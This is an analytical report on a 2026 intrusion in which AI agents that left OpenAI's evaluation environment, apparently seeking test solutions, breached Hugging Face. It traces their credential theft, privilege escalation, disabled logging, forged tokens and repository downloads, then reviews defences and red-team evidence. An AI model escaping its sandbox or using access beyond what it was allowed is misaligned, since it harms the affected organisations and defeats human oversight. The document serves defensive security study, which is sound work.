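When someone uploads a data set to Hugging Face, programs called workers read it so that visitors can preview and search it. On 11 July 2026, AI agents that had left OpenAI's evaluation environment got one of these workers to run their commands. They then used credentials stored in Hugging Face's systems to reach its machines, clusters, private network and source code. Hugging Face cut off their access two days later.

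On 16 July, Hugging Face described the intrusion in *Security incident disclosure* (2026), before it knew whose agents were responsible. On 27 July it published *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026), which reconstructs about 17,600 actions. OpenAI's technical report covers the same events from the other side, and the two accounts sometimes differ.

### The route from one worker to the source code

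A program that reads data sets needs few permissions, but this worker could reach many credentials. *Every credential was a read* (2026), an analysis of Hugging Face's reconstruction of the intrusion, lists them. It was published by Delinea, which sells access-control products. The worker's settings included cloud keys and a database password with no expiry date. The cluster had automatically given the worker a service-account token. The worker could also obtain the temporary credentials of the machine it ran on, which carried more authority than its own.

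| Step | Credential the agents used | Why the systems accepted it | Narrower permission that would have closed this route |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worker to machine | The machine's temporary credentials, then a token for a storage program | Workers could obtain the machine's credentials, and the storage program could start containers anywhere in the cluster | Workers can't obtain the machine's credentials, and the storage program can't start containers that control a machine |
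| Machine to stored secrets | Tokens for more privileged programs, valid for 24 hours | The cluster itself had issued them | Each program can read only its own secrets |
| Stored secrets to other clusters | One credential shared among clusters | It belonged to the administrators' group on each of them | A separate credential for each cluster, without administrator rights |
| Stored secrets to private network | A reusable key for enrolling test machines | Anyone with the key could enrol a machine | A key that works only from a genuine test machine |
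| Private network to source code | A key for the code repositories | The key was valid, and the request came from inside the private network | Test machines can reach only the repositories they test, and the key can't change them |

The agents gained full control of a machine by starting a container with access to everything on it. Hugging Face had no admission policy to reject such containers, although OpenAI's 2024 design included policies of this kind. OpenAI reports that the agents ran code on 41 workers and fully controlled at least one machine. Hugging Face counted eleven fully controlled machines, according to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*.

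According to Delinea, the agents first read a credential from inside a worker at 10:10 UTC on 11 July. By noze's account, they controlled a machine at 19:53 and had administrator access to several clusters at 22:43. The whole sequence took about twelve and a half hours, which fits OpenAI's figure of under 13 hours from one worker to administrative access across several clusters. The agents took almost ten of those hours to gain control of a machine and less than three to get from there to administrator access, so the first row of the table was the best place to stop them.

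It was a Saturday, and Hugging Face's monitoring had connected several warning signs correctly but rated the alert too low to call the on-call staff. The company has since changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches a responder within minutes on any day.

Between 20:23 and 21:32, the agents read a stored object containing 136 keys. A single permission exposed all of them. If Hugging Face had divided the keys evenly among eight services that could each read only their own, taking over one service would have exposed 17. But an intruder with full control of a machine can take the keys of every service running there, so services with valuable keys should also run on separate machines.

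According to Delinea, the rest of the intrusion relied on two of the 136 keys. One belonged to a connector, an internal service that gave access to many clusters. Hugging Face had mistakenly put this credential in the administrators' group, and the agents had administrator rights on two clusters within a second of using it. OpenAI's account describes more limited access, with administrator-level rights to read but not change one cluster, and a list of about 54 others. But it also reports that, in a separate cluster, agents started a container with full access to its host machine, so their access wasn't limited to reading.

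The other key let the agents join the private network, and working from inside it got them around the network-level protection on Hugging Face's code repositories. They downloaded four private repositories and collected credentials for the company's cloud accounts and internal messaging platform.

trackr.live's *Valid Credentials and Overbroad Grants* (2026) observes that after the initial foothold, nearly every step used a credential the systems were built to accept or a permission somebody had already granted. Delinea counts only 271 of the roughly 17,600 actions in the phases that reached the internal systems. That left defenders with few actions to notice, and most of those looked authorised.

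### What held

Narrow permissions did stop one branch of the intrusion. An agent running on GPT-5.6 Sol took over a different worker and obtained the temporary credentials of that worker's machine. OpenAI reports that the agent could read details of the machine and its workload, but the cluster refused its requests for wider listings and secrets.

The refusal is evidence for least privilege, though weaker than it looks. The agents on the main route also started with a machine's credentials, and they reached the secrets by obtaining tokens for programs with more authority. An agent could therefore start from a machine that couldn't read the secrets and still obtain an identity that could, much as Microsoft's old test application could give other applications access to email. The branch may also have ended because of the model involved. OpenAI had trained the research model behind most of the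 intrusion to be unusually persistent.

Other controls also worked. Hugging Face's systems refused 84 operations against stores of credentials and cluster keys. The main site's production database accepted connections only from approved addresses over a private link, and two attempts to reach it timed out. The cloud platform refused every change the agents tried to make with the machine's credentials, although the agents had marked the destructive ones as trial runs.

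The 84 refusals are a poor measure of how well the secrets were protected, because the agents needed only one successful read to get 136 keys and the number of refusals also depends on how often they tried. The database is a better example of protection, because its address restriction would have applied even if the agents had found a valid password.

Hugging Face found no evidence of tampering with public models, data sets or applications, and its published packages and container images matched their expected fingerprints. According to the company's summary, quoted in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026), the only customer content the agents accessed was five data sets apparently linked to the tests they were taking.

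This is good news for the site's users, but it doesn't prove that permissions protected the public models. OpenAI and Hugging Face both believe the agents were looking for test solutions, in which case the agents would have had little reason to alter a model. To credit least privilege, Hugging Face would need to show that the agents tried to alter a model and failed because they lacked permission. Dubach makes a similar point about software in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*: the absence of an unauthorised release doesn't mean that nobody had the permissions to make one.

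The agents did have that kind of permission for some private repositories. According to noze, Hugging Face's review found no unauthorised changes to the code. OpenAI reports that the agents modified a private repository, opened a draft proposal and set off an automated test that contacted an outside address. The proposal was never merged or released. Dubach writes that no unauthorised change shipped, which is compatible with both accounts.

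The companies' accounts also differ on the damage from a stolen signing key, which let the agents create valid identity tokens. Delinea, relying on Hugging Face's reconstruction, writes that investigators saw these tokens used only to read the agents' own private data sets. OpenAI reports that an agent used one of the tokens to download a 731 MB private file from a user's account.

### How a zero-trust network carried the intruders

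Hugging Face's private network ran on Tailscale, a product that links a company's machines through encrypted connections and checks each connection against the company's rules. Tailscale (2026) calls it a zero-trust network, and wrote in its review that the whole point of zero trust is to prevent lateral movement. The agents still used the network to move further into the company, and did so without finding any flaw in the product.

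The key they used belonged to Hugging Face's automated testing system. It enrolled new test machines as follows:

1. A machine presents the key.
2. Tailscale confirms that the key is genuine and still in force.
3. The machine receives a tag that marks it as a test machine.
4. Tailscale checks each of the machine's later connections against the rules for that tag.

All four steps worked as designed when the agents used the key from computers outside Hugging Face. The rules limited what a test machine could reach, but no step verified that a computer joining with the key was a test machine. The key was a bearer credential, so anyone who held it could obtain a valid identity, and the rules then applied correctly to that identity.

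Google guards against this by checking each device against its inventory, but an inventory is harder to keep for test machines, which may exist for only a few minutes. A reusable key can enrol these machines without a person present, which is convenient but also made the key very useful to the agents.

The agents used it to enrol devices of their own 181 times over several days, according to Tailscale and Delinea. The figure is sometimes misread, for example by noze, as the number of enrolled devices the agents reached. Most enrolments came from one outside service for running code, so the total probably includes many repeats from the same place.

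Where a company still needs keys, Tailscale recommends single-use ones. If a real test machine had already used such a key, the agents' copy would not have worked. If the agents had used it first, they would have had one enrolment instead of 181, but one would still have been enough to enter the network.

The company could also have required separate approval for each new machine. Tailscale's Tailnet Lock feature does this by requiring a trusted machine to sign every enrolment. With some extra work, the company could have set that machine to refuse any supposed test machine whose address was outside the expected range. This would probably have stopped the outside computers, though not an intruder on a real test machine.

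Logs could also have helped catch the agents. The agents turned off logging on the machines they enrolled, but the machines they connected to can also record the traffic, so a connection that appears in only one machine's log is suspicious. A company has to turn these logs on and write a rule that raises an alarm when they don't match. Tailscale concedes that this is a lot of work.

### Replacing the keys

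Hugging Face replaced all the credentials its infrastructure used, including those for clusters the agents never entered, and rebuilt a core cluster from scratch. Delinea argues that long-lived shared keys make this necessary, because nobody can prove where a copied key did or didn't work.

Many companies put off replacing keys because doing so might break something. GitGuardian found that 64% of the valid secrets it discovered in 2022 still worked in January 2026, according to The Hacker News' *Credential Remediation Is Slow When You Don't Know What Will Break* (2026). GitGuardian sells tools for finding leaked secrets, and the figure covers only the secrets it found, but an intruder who collects old keys could expect many of them to work.

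The alternative is to keep fewer long-lived keys where programs can read them. There are three main ways to do this, and a company can combine them.

### Workload identity federation

In workload identity federation, a service accepts a cloud platform's word about which program is making a request. For Hugging Face's test machines, it would have worked like this:

1. The company tells Tailscale which cloud platform to trust, which test jobs may join the network and what each may reach.
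2. When a test job starts, it requests an identity token from the platform. The platform knows which job this is because it is running it.
3. The platform signs a token that names the job and expires soon.
4. Tailscale verifies the signature with the platform's public key and checks the expiry time. It also compares the job's name with the company's rule.
5. If everything matches, the job's machine joins the network with the tag for that job.

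The company then has no enrolment key to store. The agents could have requested a token from inside a data-set worker, but the token would have identified the worker, and Tailscale would have refused it. They couldn't have requested one from a computer outside Hugging Face's cloud. Tailscale already offered this feature in July and wrote that too few customers used it.

Federation fails if an intruder can run code inside a genuine test job, because that code receives a valid token. The agents came close to this on 13 July, when they got a test job in one of Hugging Face's repositories to contact an outside address. Delinea reports that rules about what the testing system could run blocked a wider compromise. A company that adopts federation therefore has to protect the code its test jobs run as carefully as it used to protect the key.

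Even a short-lived token can be copied and used from another machine before it expires. During the intrusion, agents copied a machine's temporary credentials and used them from two outside hosting providers. If Tailscale accepts any unexpired token, an intruder who copies one from a test job can do the same. The company can prevent this by binding the token to the job or checking the address it comes from. It must also remove the machine from the network when the job finishes, because the token's expiry doesn't do that.

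The arrangement depends on keeping the key that signs the tokens secret. Hugging Face kept one of its own signing keys among the secrets the agents could read, and the agents used it to forge identity tokens. The signing key belongs in a separate service that signs approved requests and never releases the key to a workload.

### Vaults that issue temporary credentials

Some services can't check identity tokens and accept only a password or key. A vault can give a program a temporary one. Take the database password that Hugging Face's workers carried in their settings:

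1. An administrator gives the vault a powerful database account. The vault uses this account itself and never hands it out.
2. A worker proves its identity to the vault, perhaps with a token from the cloud platform, and requests access to the database.
3. The vault checks its rules and creates a new database account that has only the rights this worker needs.
4. The worker connects with the new account's password.
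5. After a set time, such as 15 minutes, the vault deletes the account. A worker that is still busy has to request another.

The agents logged in to the database at 19:59, nearly ten hours after they first read a credential inside a worker. The database password still worked because it was permanent. A 15-minute password copied that morning would have expired long before the login.

But they still controlled workers that evening, and a worker can always request a new password. Keeping access from then until the last recorded action on 13 July would have taken about 170 requests, each of which would have looked like a normal renewal. A vault helps most once the intruder has lost control of the workload, because there is no old password left to find and cancel. Until then, the narrow rights on each temporary account limit the damage.

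Many credentials that people call temporary last much longer than fifteen minutes. The tokens the agents obtained for more privileged programs lasted 24 hours, but the agents took less than three hours to go from controlling a machine to administering several clusters.

A vault can become another large store of keys, like the one at OpenAI from which agents read 956 secrets. If one workload's identity is allowed to request credentials for every database, an intruder who takes over that workload can collect them all, and their short lifetimes give little protection. The vault also still has powerful accounts of its own, which somebody has to protect and regularly replace.

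Tailscale says that temporary credentials take a lot of work to set up and that people tend not to do it. Every application has to handle a password that changes while it is running, and if the vault fails, they can all stop working at once.

### Proxies that add a credential

A program that uses a temporary password can still read it, and so can an intruder inside the program. A credential-adding proxy keeps the password out of the program altogether:

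1. The worker sends its request to the proxy, with proof of its own identity but no database password.
2. The proxy checks whether this worker may make this request.
3. If so, the proxy adds the password and passes the request to the database.
4. The proxy returns the result to the worker and logs what it did.

An intruder who reads everything in the worker finds no database password to use elsewhere. Defenders can also cut off access in one place. Delinea says its proxy is designed to end a session within five seconds of a rule change, which is much faster than tracking down copies of a password.

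The intruder can still send requests from the worker. At Hugging Face, agents used workers' credentials to read rows from private data sets. If the workers needed to read those rows for their normal job, a proxy would have allowed the same requests. It could have refused unusual requests or limited how many it allowed, but only if somebody had written detailed enough rules. The worker also needs a bound credential to identify itself to the proxy.

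The proxy holds many valuable credentials. Hugging Face's connector posed a similar danger because it stood between staff or programs and many clusters, and its one shared credential gave administrator rights on each. Replacing 136 scattered keys with one proxy gives a company a single system to defend, but an intruder who takes over that system could use all the credentials it holds. The proxy should run on its own machines and do nothing else. Its operators also need to prevent services from repeating the credential that the proxy adds to a request in their responses, since OpenAI's agents captured some credentials that way.

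### Who recommends these remedies

Most of the detailed advice about this intrusion comes from companies that sell the remedies. Tailscale offers federation for its own network and had recently bought a company that makes a proxy for adding credentials. Tailscale wrote that this proxy, "fully deployed", would have prevented the agents from reading the 136 keys. Delinea sells vaults and proxies, and matches its products to steps in the intrusion. Akeyless, which sells a competing secrets-management service, also relates its product to the timeline of the intrusion.

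These claims are plausible, but none of the companies reports testing its product against the same agents. Getting a product "fully deployed" is also much of the difficulty. Hugging Face already had a private network with rules for each kind of machine, and one reusable key undermined them. A proxy that covered 135 of the 136 keys might still have missed that one.

A vendor's commercial interest can also affect how it describes an intrusion. Delinea says that ten of the twelve steps it identifies were credential reads, which makes products that hide credentials look like the obvious answer. But in its own step-by-step list, Delinea labels only four of them as reads. The others include running code, creating tokens and using access the agents had already gained. Hiding credentials would not have taken away the storage program's right to start containers or removed the connector from the administrators'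 group.

The companies' claims are more convincing when they don't help sales. Tailscale admits that it hadn't made the safer options obvious enough. It also reports that its protection against copying a machine's identity is off by default on Linux and Windows because it caused problems on some customers' hardware. That protection wouldn't have helped here, since the agents enrolled new machines and didn't need to copy an existing one.

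Delinea's most useful recommendation is probably to stop workers from obtaining their machine's credentials, which Delinea considers the most effective single change. Hugging Face has now done this for every workload. A company can do it by changing settings, without buying anything from Delinea.

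## Red-team exercises and segmentation experiments: measured effects on lateral movement

OpenAI and Hugging Face have described which permissions the agents used in the July 2026 intrusion. Neither company can say how far the same agents would have got with narrower permissions, because nobody has repeated the intrusion to test this.

Incident reports are also a skewed sample, because a company that loses customer data often has to disclose it, while one that stops an intruder at the first laptop can stay silent and may not even notice the attempt. Cloudflare's account of the phishing text messages sent to its staff in 2022 is a rare published example of an attack that failed.

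Raw counts of intrusions can make a good control look bad. Suppose intruders attack 1,000 companies that use a control and 100 that don't. They get into 10% of the companies with the control and 50% of those without it. The press could then report 100 intrusions at companies with the control and only 50 at the others, although the control cut the risk by four-fifths.

Companies also tend to change several things at once after an intrusion, as Twilio did in 2022. If the next attack on Twilio fails, it will be hard to tell which change stopped it.

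Red-team exercises avoid some of these problems. A red team is authorised to attack an organisation as a real intruder would, and it records its starting point and steps and knows which attempts failed. Researchers have also used models of real networks to measure the effects of segmentation, because in a model they can change one thing and keep the rest constant.

### Exercises at five organisations

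CISA (2023) describes a three-month exercise in 2022 at a large operator of critical infrastructure. In 2023 CISA ran its SilentShield exercise against a federal agency without warning the agency's defenders, and it published the results in 2024. CISA's *Enhancing Cyber Resilience* (2024) covers an exercise at a second infrastructure operator. The Hacker News' *CISA Red Team Compromised Two Critical Infrastructure Orgs, One Detected Nothing* (2026) summarises two more exercises, which CISA ran at the same time with similar techniques.

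CISA's team took over the Windows domain that each of the five organisations relied on. A domain is a group of accounts and machines under central control, and whoever takes it over can act as almost any user in it.

| Organisation | First foothold | How far the team spread | What it didn't reach | What defenders noticed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Infrastructure operator, 2022 | Two workstations, by phishing | The domain, several sites and workstations next to sensitive systems | Two sensitive systems | Nothing before the staged events at the end |
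| Federal agency, 2023 | An unpatched web server and, separately, a phished workstation | The domain, sensitive servers and a partner organisation | Windows machines, when starting from the web server | The security team noticed nothing for five months |
| Infrastructure operator, published 2024 | A web server with a back door left from an earlier security test | The domain and several sensitive systems | The network of industrial devices | Much of the activity on Linux machines, after a warning from CISA |
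| Government-services organisation, published 2026 | A web application with default passwords, then four workstations | The domain, three sensitive systems and the cloud | No barrier reported | Nothing |
| Water organisation, published 2026 | Three phished workstations, then a machine its own staff supplied | The domain, sensitive systems and the cloud | The industrial control systems | The phished workstations, within 20 minutes |

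### Where MFA and separation stopped the team

In the 2022 exercise, the team had a user's password for one of the two sensitive systems, but an MFA prompt stopped it. The exercise ended before the team could try to bypass the prompt, so the result shows a delay of unknown length. MFA worked where the organisation required it, as at Cloudflare, but many users elsewhere in the organisation had no smart card protection, and the team used their accounts to move through the domain.

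That organisation had also divided its network by site, with firewalls between the sites. But the firewalls let the servers that managed staff computers communicate with every site, so the team used those servers to move between sites. At one site, only the domain's central servers could communicate between the public and private halves, but the team already controlled those servers. OpenAI's package mirror was a similar exception.

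At the federal agency, separate accounts rather than network segmentation held the red team back, and only from its first foothold. The team took over every machine in the web server's part of the network but couldn't get from there into Windows, which CISA attributes to a lack of credentials. It gained a second foothold when an employee fell for a phishing message. Once it had Windows credentials, it showed that the network between the two parts was open and that it could cross unnoticed.

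CISA's red team failed to breach the industrial network in either of the two exercises where CISA reports an attempt. In the exercise published in 2024, the team reached a database of readings from the industrial devices but never found a path to the devices themselves. At the water organisation, it got onto a machine in the buffer zone before the control systems, but couldn't establish remote control of it because the machine couldn't connect to the internet. Defenders also noticed the activity on this machine, according to Expert Insights' *CISA Red Team Reached Two Cloud Tenants Despite Very Different SOC Maturity* (2026), so egress control may not be the only reason the team was stopped.

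### What the defenders noticed

At the end of the 2022 exercise, the team staged 13 events that should have provoked a response. The organisation did not react to ten of them, including the creation of an administrator account and the transfer of a gigabyte of mock sensitive data out of the network. CISA considered the organisation's security mature. Its service accounts had strong passwords, and the team found nothing easy to exploit on more than three million internet addresses.

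The two exercises published in 2026 come closest to a controlled comparison. The government organisation received alerts about the red team's activity, but thousands of false alarms obscured them. Staff dismissed one real alert because they couldn't find out who owned the server. The organisation didn't know about the intrusion until CISA told it afterwards (Paganini, 2026, *CISA Red Team Fully Compromised Two Critical Infrastructure Orgs*). The water organisation isolated its three compromised workstations after 2, 10 and 20 minutes.

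CISA then tested what would have happened if the water organisation had missed the phishing. The organisation's staff gave the red team a foothold on an ordinary machine, and the team took over that domain too, partly by using a service account's password stored in plain text. Fast detection had protected the network despite its badly excessive permissions, but that protection depended on the defenders catching every foothold.

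Both organisations were also weak at controlling programs' accounts in the cloud. According to Expert Insights, neither restricted the conditions under which such an account could log in, and CISA's team has never seen an organisation use such restrictions during its exercises. Neither had a mature way to cancel stolen tokens. These weaknesses matter to AI developers because most requests in a research cluster come from programs.

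The five exercises aren't a random sample, because several of the organisations asked for theirs and CISA doesn't publish every one, though CISA does write that taking over the domain is not unusual in most of its exercises. More importantly, the results can't show how much any one control helped, because nobody attacked the same network before and after a single change.

### Fewer connections, almost the same reach

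In *Towards a Zero-Trust Micro-segmentation Network Security Strategy*, Basta, Ikram and colleagues (2021) modelled the effect of micro-segmentation, which sets separate connection rules for small groups of machines. They used data from a university network with 300 machines and a care organisation's network with 238. One of the four authors worked for ditno, which sells micro-segmentation.

| Measure | University | Care organisation |
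|---|---|---|
| Pairs of machines that may connect directly | Down 95.5% | Down 94.7% |
| Pairs connected directly or through other machines | Down 5.6% | Down 27.3% |
| Average steps between connected machines | From 1 to 2.14 | From 1 to 2.17 |
| Estimated risk of compromise, averaged over the attack model | Down 20% | Not calculated |

The 95% reduction is accurate, but an intruder at the university could still reach more than 94% of the places they could reach before. Indirect routes remained because services such as backup and login connect to nearly everything. The care organisation had fewer of these services and benefited more. Similarly, removing one arrow from the small access graph lengthened the thief's route to the weights but did not reduce the number of parts the thief could reach.

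The baseline overstates the improvement in direct connections, because Basta and colleagues assumed that every machine could originally contact every other on every port, and a real network usually has some restrictions already. The figures for indirect reach probably understate the improvement, because Basta and colleagues also assumed that an intruder could use every permitted connection to take over the next machine. In practice, each step needs a software flaw or a working credential. If an intruder succeeds at half of all steps, a particular two-step route works only a quarter of the time.

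The 20% figure accounts for software flaws found in a scan of the university's machines. It's much smaller than 95% because segmentation doesn't repair any flaws. In the paper's example, the chance that an attacker could run code on one machine fell from 0.80 to 0.64. The shortest attack route in the university's network stayed at two steps, although the number of two-step routes fell from 359 to 265.

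Combining measures seems to work better than using one alone. *Enterprise Cyber Resiliency Against Lateral Movement* (2019) models the links between users, machines and applications as a graph. With no preventive action, an intruder in the model could compromise more than half of the machines. Segmentation combined with hardening, which makes individual attack steps less likely to succeed, greatly reduced that share. The model doesn't include anyone defending the network or an attacker who adapts.

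### One score for a whole network

A security team can measure direct connections on its own network with fairly little effort. Dube (2026), in *How segmented is my network?*, proposes a score equal to the share of machine pairs that are blocked from communicating. Testing every pair would take too long, but a random sample of 97 pairs estimates the score to within ten percentage points, with 95% confidence, however large the network is. Even if none of the 97 pairs can connect, Dube calculates that up to about 1.5% of all pairs might be open, which in a network of 10,000 machines would let the average machine contact 150 others.

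The score excludes indirect routes by design, and this matters in the small access graph. The graph's eight parts form 28 pairs, nine of which are directly linked, so the score is 19/28, or 68%.

| Change | Score | Parts the laptop thief can reach |
|---|---|---|
| None | 68% | 7 |
| Cluster jobs can't read every model | 71% | 7 |
| A second person approves code changes | 71% | 4 |
| Both | 75% | 3 |

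Two changes with the same score have very different results for the thief. The score helps show that a network has become more open since the last quarter, but a company that sets it as a target could put its effort into connections that no intruder needs. Dube describes an earlier measure that estimates how likely an intruder is to complete a chain of steps. This is closer to what a defender wants to know, but it requires assumptions about the attacker and far more computation.

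### Automated attackers

In the exercise published in 2024, CISA's team needed about two weeks to get from its first foothold to control of the domain. The agents at Hugging Face gained administrator access to several clusters in about half a day. The comparison is rough because the systems differed and the human team was trying to avoid detection, but it suggests that defenders should plan on having hours rather than days to respond.

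Fast defenders could still stop the agents. The agents spent most of that half-day getting control of a first machine, while the water organisation needed at most 20 minutes to isolate a workstation.

Results from simulated company networks are hard to interpret without knowing whether anybody was defending the network. An agent that reaches the last machine in an undefended simulation has shown that it can find and follow a route. The water organisation had such a route too, but the red team couldn't use it until the organisation's staff let the team back in. A simulation with no defenders tests the network's permissions and the attacker's skill, but it can't be used to estimate how often the attack would succeed against a company that is watching for intruders.

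Anthropic disclosed in July 2026 that its models had entered three organisations' systems during misconfigured tests. The disclosure is more worrying than a benchmark result because the systems were real. But like other incident evidence, a count of successful entries can't give a success rate without the number of failed attempts, or show which defences mattered without details of what each organisation had in place.

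### How much carries over to a research cluster

The percentages from office networks probably don't apply to research clusters. Most of CISA's routes to full control went through Windows accounts, while these clusters usually run Linux with software such as Kubernetes. Machines training the same model also have to exchange data constantly, and separating them would stop the training, so it makes more sense to isolate each job than each machine.

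In a hypothetical cluster of 4,000 machines running four jobs of 1,000 machines each, Dube's score is about 75% if machines can communicate only within their own job. Adding one storage server that all 4,000 can contact changes the score by less than a tenth of a percentage point, and a sample of 97 pairs would almost certainly miss the change. But an intruder who takes over the server may be able to get from any job to the other three.

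The weaknesses behind the percentages are much more likely to carry over. The Linux part of the exercise published in 2024 looks a lot like a research environment. Hundreds of users kept their files on one shared store, and a setting made for a few old systems let the team read all of it from a single compromised server. The team found 61 private login keys there. It obtained the keys of two highly privileged accounts that had full control of hundreds of servers. Most of the Linux machines had no direct internet access, so the team sent its traffic through an internal gateway that did.

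The team also tested egress control. Its first attempt to send out a gigabyte of mock data failed, probably because a filter blocked it, but a second in 100-megabyte pieces succeeded. Defenders blocked the destination hours later. A terabyte of model weights would take 10,000 such pieces, which gives defenders more time, but only if they limit the total sent and not just the size of each transfer. At the federal agency, a fault in one of the red team's programs produced eight gigabytes of traffic in an afternoon, and no tool flagged it as unusual.

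In the exercise published in 2024, defenders noticed that someone was using a central management server's key at unusual times and for unusually long sessions, which led them to discover that the red team had taken over the server. An AI developer could watch for the same signs, though the irregular hours of research jobs would make normal use harder to define.

### A test an AI company could run

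An AI company could fill much of this gap by attacking the same environment under its current access policy and again under one that differs in a single respect, such as letting each training job read only its own project's models. In the small access graph, this restriction lengthens the route to the weights without closing it, so the test would measure how much the extra steps hinder an attacker.

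1. The company builds a copy of its environment with the usual jobs and staff activity but no real secrets. A file of random numbers, as large as a real model, stands in for the weights. The copy has no connection to the real environment, which is essential if the attackers are AI agents.
2. Each attacker starts with the same foothold, such as an ordinary researcher's logged-in laptop, and has ten days.
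3. The company assigns attackers to the two policies at random and rebuilds the copy after every run. No attacker tries both, because knowledge from one run would help in the next.
4. The security staff monitor the copy with their normal tools. They record when they would act and what they would do, but they let the attack continue.

The fourth step lets the company measure reach and detection in the same run. Suppose the staff would have isolated the laptop at hour 8. If the attacker reached the weights at hour 30, the defence would probably have worked. If the attacker reached them by hour 7, the defence would have failed, even though the staff detected the intrusion.

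| Measure | How to record it |
|---|---|
| Time to reach the weights | Hours until the attacker first reads the stand-in file, or "not reached" after ten days |
| Systems reached | A list of every system and credential the attacker controlled, not only a total |
| Time to detection | Hours until a person decides to act, since an alert that nobody reads protects nothing |
| Cost to researchers | Legitimate jobs that failed or waited because of the policy |

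The company should report what share of attackers had reached the weights by the end of each day. If it averaged the times of only those who succeeded, a policy that stopped all but the fastest attackers would look worse.

A handful of runs isn't enough to compare two policies. If attackers reach the weights in four of five runs under the old policy and two of five under the new one, the difference could easily be luck. If they succeed in 16 of 20 runs under the old policy and six of 20 under the new one, the success rate falls by 50 percentage points, with a plausible range of roughly 23 to 77. Few companies could pay for 40 human red-team exercises, but AI agents could do most of the runs, and a few human teams could check whether the agents had missed a route that a person would find.

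The company should repeat the test from other footholds, such as a cluster job or a connected coding tool. At the federal agency, testing only from the web server would have made the separation look sound. The company should also commit in advance to giving the results to an outside auditor, whichever policy does better. Otherwise only favourable results will become public, and the evidence will be skewed again, this time towards success.
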